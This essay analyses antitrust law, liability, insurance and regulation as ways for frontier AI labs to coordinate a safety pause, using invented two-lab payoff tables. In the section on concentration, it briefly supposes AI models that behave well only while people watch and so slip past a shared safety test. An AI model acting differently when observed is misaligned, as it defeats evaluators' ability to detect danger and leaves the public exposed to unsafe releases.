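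But an enforcer affects the risk of catastrophe whether or not she thinks about it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a lab's chief lawyer has to ask whether the company wants years of litigation. If two labs would have slowed down together but their lawyers advised against it, the enforcer's known hostility to coordination is part of the reason they kept going.

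Khan can reply that many laws have side effects like this. An enforcer who thinks the law blocks something valuable can ask Congress for a narrow exemption without deciding herself how dangerous AI is. Khan could easily have done this as chair, but she is not known to have done so. Her reply also depends on Congress acting in time, and Felstead calls a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely one in the near term.

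### Whether concentration adds to the danger

In the same interview, Khan said that closed, centralised systems can lead to uniformity and be easier to hack. If most hospitals and banks run on one company's model, a flaw in it can affect all of them at once, and an attacker has to break into only one company.

Connecting this to catastrophe requires a reconstruction, though a fairly natural one. Labs that adopt a common safety test also share its blind spots. If the test misses models that behave well only while people are watching, every lab may release such models believing they are safe. Safety coordination could then make accidents rarer but larger.

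Alford, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, goes further in *AI Antitrust Enforcement Supports Consumers, National Security*, claiming that healthy domestic competition will "create the proper pacing" for safe AI.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build a powerful AI first, each able to gain speed by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can increase the danger. More labs can also mean more risk even if nobody skimps. If each of five labs has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 14%, close to Khan's figure.

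The effect of having more labs therefore depends on the kind of disaster. When people use many different models, an attack on one of them does less damage. But if any one lab could start a catastrophe, each new lab adds another chance of it happening. Khan's remark about hacking is sound, but it applies much less to extinction.

Opponents of concentration can answer that they do not need more labs at the frontier. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in the Yale Law & Policy Review, count utility law, public options and "cooperative governance" among the antimonopoly tools for AI. Utility-style rules might, for example, require a leading lab to sell access to its model to everyone on equal terms, which would give some competitors less reason to build their own. Such rules would reduce a lab's power without adding a competitor to the race, so opponents of concentration can have good reason to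 supervise large labs without wanting those labs to race.

### Making upstream companies pay

Khan also argued in 2023 that responsibility should fall on the upstream companies that can prevent harm, as in the FTC's robocall cases. A phone provider that carries millions of illegal calls can check who its customers are, and an AI company whose software clones voices is in a similar position with the scammers who use it. As chair, Khan applied the argument to fraud, not extinction. In September 2026, as a private citizen, she applied it to labs that release dangerous products.

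If the argument works, nobody needs a pacing agreement, because labs that expect to pay for disasters will slow down on their own. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said roughly this the day after Amodei published his essay. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down without asking anyone's permission. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack, and that the market already punished unpredictable models. He also suggested that the two "agree not to build" superintelligence, the kind of promise that Section 1 may forbid.

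### Two invented labs

How far liability can replace an agreement depends on how much a lab stands to lose. Suppose two labs each decide whether to race or pause. The numbers are invented, and one unit could be a billion dollars. If both labs race, each earns 40. If only one races, it earns 70 and the other 10. If both pause, each earns 35. The chance of a catastrophe is 15% if both race, 11% if one does and 5% if neither does. A catastrophe costs each lab everything it owns, which is 100, no matter which lab caused it.

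A lab's expected result is its profit minus its expected loss. When both race, for instance, each lab expects 40 minus 15% of 100, or 25. The last column shows the results if each lab had to bear a loss of 1,000 instead of 100.

| What the labs do | Profit | Chance of catastrophe | Expected result if a lab can lose 100 | Expected result if a lab can lose 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 40 each | 15% | 25 each | −110 each |
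| One races, one pauses | 70 for the racer, 10 for the other | 11% | 59 for the racer, −1 for the other | −40 for the racer, −100 for the other |
| Both pause | 35 each | 5% | 30 each | −15 each |

A lab that can lose only 100 does better by racing, whatever its competitor does. If the competitor races, the lab gets 25 by racing and −1 by pausing. If the competitor pauses, the lab gets 59 by racing and 30 by pausing. Both labs therefore race and get 25 each, although they would have got 30 each if they had paused together. Urging labs to pause does little to change this. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no lab paused.

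A lab that bears a loss of 1,000, however, does better by pausing, whether its competitor races (−100 against −110) or pauses (−15 against −40). Both labs therefore pause without communicating. In that case Sacks is right, and an enforcer who forbids pacing agreements does not make anyone less safe.

Between these cases, the labs' interests change as the possible loss grows:

| Loss each lab would bear | What the labs do |
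|---|---|
| Less than 50 | Both race, and neither wants a joint pause |
| 50 to about 583 | Both race, although both would prefer a joint pause |
| About 583 to 750 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| More than 750 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

When the loss is between 583 and 750, the labs need reassurance more than a promise. Outside evaluators could reassure them by reporting publicly whether each lab has paused, and each lab could then decide for itself. This is a good argument for Amodei's embedded evaluators.

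Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute built a more elaborate model of a two-player race. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes it, the result depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of AI, and how sure the players are that the prize exists. In the outcome called "Trust", both players would rather pause, but each fears the other will cheat. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The example leaves out that danger because its invented labs are equally strong. According to the article, the laggard in the model stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not when its chips are taken away. The labs in the example also change their behaviour when they have more to lose.

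With a loss of 1,000, however, each lab expects to lose 15 even if both pause, so both would do better to close. Closing may be right for a business that exposes everyone else to disaster, but it would be a mistake if AI greatly benefits customers and the public in ways that don't show up in the labs' profits.

### When the damage exceeds what a lab owns

The limit of 100 in the example is a familiar problem in the economics of law. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) studies people and companies that cannot pay the full amount they are liable for. Someone who owns 100 loses 100 whether the damage is 1,000 or a million, so the larger liability gives her no more reason to be careful. She will tend to take too little care even under strict liability, which holds her liable for the harm she causes whether or not she was at fault.

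Small companies are one worry. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI tools for legal advice, describes start-ups that can serve thousands of users cheaply but could not pay for even a small part of the harm if their software made the same mistake for all of them.

Frontier labs can pay much more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers whether they could survive a judgment of about $20 billion, roughly what insurers could cover. A large lab might well survive it. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it recently went public. Liability should therefore give a lab that size a strong reason to prevent the kind of cyberattack Sacks mentioned.

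A pandemic that killed a million Americans, however, would cause a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life, more than six times that valuation. The valuation also exaggerates what victims could collect, because it consists largely of hopes for future profits, which would disappear after such a disaster. If everyone died, nobody could collect anything. Khan's argument about upstream responsibility thus works well for scams and for large accidents that a lab can pay for, but it fails for the outcome she gave a 15% chance.

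Governments could try to fix the problem with liability by making labs buy insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve incentives when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken them when they cannot. In the example, suppose each lab must insure itself for another 900. An insurer that can see whether labs race or pause charges each of them 135 if both race and 45 if both pause. The labs then face the same choices as if they bore the whole 1,000, so they pause. An insurer that cannot tell racing from pausing has to charge the same premium for both, so the premium does not affect the choice and both labs race as before.

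*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a variant borrowed from the nuclear industry. Developers of frontier models would be strictly and exclusively liable for certain disasters, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and would have to carry insurance. In the example, a cap of 800 would be enough to make both labs pause. In reality, the cap would have to be far above $20 billion to change how a lab treats the risk of a pandemic, and it is unclear who would sell the insurance.

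Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, has suggested making labs pay for the risk of an uninsurable disaster before one happens. If a lab caused a smaller accident that showed it had also been risking such a disaster, a court could add punitive damages while the lab still existed and could pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and might violate constitutional due process, and that companies might not learn much from such an indirect signal. The paper proposes government as the insurer of last resort, but concedes that governments cannot pay for an existential catastrophe either.

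### Why wanting a deal proves little

Liability thus leaves a range of harms for which labs may need an agreement in order to slow down. Both sincere labs that need an agreement and labs that want a cartel will ask for one.

Suppose the invented labs sign an agreement that they call a pause. They drop some costly projects and delay some releases, but change nothing that affects safety, so the risk stays at 15%. Each lab's profit rises from 40 to 50 at its customers' expense, because they have fewer new products to choose from. Each lab now expects 35, so it prefers this deal both to racing, which would give it 25, and to the real pause, which would give it 30.

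An enforcer might test whether a pause is real by checking whether the labs give up money. In the real pause each lab's profit falls from 40 to 35, while in the sham it rises. But a real pause could be profitable. If the agreement cut the risk to 5% and raised profits to 50, each lab would expect 45, and the public would be safer as well. A rise in profit is therefore a warning sign but not proof of a sham. The enforcer would also have to estimate what the labs would have earned without the agreement, and the risk, which is even harder to estimate.

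What a lab does alone is better evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic, for instance, delayed its next model by about six weeks without any promise from another lab. A company that only wanted a cartel would have little reason to accept a pause that its competitors could exploit. Such a company might still want the good publicity, and six weeks is not long, so the delay is modest evidence. The delay also does not show that a joint agreement would be well designed.

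### How labs could pause together

Scholars who study AI and antitrust have mostly asked how labs could cooperate within the law. *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, is the most detailed proposal for a pause. Under their plan, frontier models would be tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it. Other developers would be told and would stop work on similar models until the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

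They considered four versions, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, analysed the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | What makes a lab pause | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Low, because the labs have not agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | Considerable, because courts may treat it as an illegal limit on output |
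| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | Easier to defend, though one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None from obeying the law |

The auditor also makes a sham pause harder. If a pause can begin only when a model fails a fixed test, the labs cannot declare one whenever they want to raise prices. They could still cheat by choosing a test that models fail when it suits them, so someone else would have to choose the test.

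O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, considered a code of professional ethics that would forbid AI engineers to build unsafe systems, much as medical ethics forbids doctors to give unscientific treatments. Courts have sometimes judged such codes under the rule of reason when a professional body issued them, they did not directly set prices or output, and they corrected a market failure. O'Keefe claims only that a lawyer could plausibly argue for rule-of-reason review, not that the code would survive it.

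His route is also oddly limited, because the benefits of the code must reach the people who buy the product. Its defenders could cite one market failure, that clients know less than engineers about whether a system is safe, but they could not cite the danger to the public. In the two-lab example, nearly all the benefit of the pause goes to outsiders, so this defence would leave out the best reason for pausing.

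European law gives AI companies slightly more scope to cooperate, because it explicitly exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen forms of cooperation, including a "windfall clause", under which companies would share enormous profits from AI, and OpenAI's "assist clause", a promise to stop competing with a careful project that gets close to human-level AI and to help it instead. They concluded that careful design should avoid serious legal problems. But they assumed that people want both competition law and cooperation to succeed, and did not ask whether competition law makes AI safer or more dangerous overall, which is the question that divides Khan's critics and defenders.

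Careful design has limits too, because the terms that keep labs from cheating also help a plaintiff prove that the labs have an agreement. In his 2025 paper, Felstead proposed that Congress amend the research Act to allow pauses for specific dangers, provided that the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

Felstead fears a catastrophe and wants labs to coordinate, yet he calls antitrust scepticism of competitors' agreements "well-founded" and opposes a general exemption. Six years earlier, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) also supported joint work among labs but warned that it must not become cover for harming consumers. People who take the danger seriously can therefore share some of Khan's distrust. They differ from her mainly because they have described an agreement they would accept.

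### Limits set by public authority

Anyone who wants a pause but distrusts the labs can ask the government to impose one. Khan did not make this argument as chair. Her October 2026 article came close to it but did not endorse limiting the pace of development, so the full argument is a reconstruction.

A public limit has advantages over an agreement besides avoiding Section 1. The American Conservative quotes Amodei as saying that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A regulator can also act before anyone is hurt, which matters when a lab could not pay for the damage afterwards. According to Hot Air's summary, Amodei's November proposal would require a risk assessment before a lab trains a new frontier model or uses it internally.

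A fairly modest penalty can be enough to make both labs pause. In the example where each lab can lose only 100, suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 30 on any lab that races. If its competitor races, a lab then gets −5 from racing and −1 from pausing. If its competitor pauses, it gets 29 from racing and 30 from pausing. Each lab does better by pausing whatever the other does, so both pause without having to trust each other.

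But companies that can mislead an antitrust enforcer can also mislead Congress. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A sham pause would do more harm if it were written into law, because nobody could challenge it under the antitrust laws. Sacks doubts the independence of the proposed evaluators and wrote that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". The American Conservative makes a similar complaint but notes that METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

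A public limit may also be hard to enforce. Amodei used the SALT agreements on American and Soviet missiles as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training an AI's successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions.

Inspectors inside the labs could solve much of this problem, at least in countries that admit them. Holland & Knight report that Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. If the government employed the evaluators, or at least chose and paid them, the complaints about METR would be much weaker. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) suggests two other models, FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the power grid. Both draw on the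 industry's expertise, but a federal agency supervises each. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the labs' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", yet they too propose a way to structure talks about safety until Washington leads.

The risk that companies will capture a regulator is a weak reason to prefer a private agreement, which they control from the start. Outsiders can at least comment on a proposed rule and challenge it in court, and voters can replace the people who wrote it. Delay is a more serious objection to government regulation, since Congress often takes longer to pass a law than the six to twelve months in Amodei's warning.

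Suspicion of pacing agreements is sound where liability or regulation already gives labs reason to slow down on their own. If those labs ask for an agreement, they probably want something else from it. Where neither gives them that reason, suspicion can do great harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost people outside the two labs 10,000. A real pause would lower its probability by ten percentage points, saving them an expected 1,000. A sham pause would cost customers 20, which the labs would keep as extra profit. If an enforcer has no other way to reduce the danger and customers lose little by waiting for new models, she should allow the deal even if she sees only a 2% chance that it is real.

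That result should make the enforcer uneasy, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can justify almost any cartel this way. The calculation also leaves out what happens if she refuses. Khan feared that an exemption would replace regulation. If the enforcer gives the deal a 10% chance of being real, allowing it is worth 82 to the public, which is an expected saving of 100 minus an expected overcharge of 18. If refusing makes a law that would reduce the risk just as much ten percentage points more likely, refusing is worth 100, and she should refuse. If refusing makes such a law only one point more likely, it is worth 10, and she should allow the deal. Someone who shares Khan's fears but expects little from Congress therefore has reason to accept a supervised pause that Khan might have opposed.
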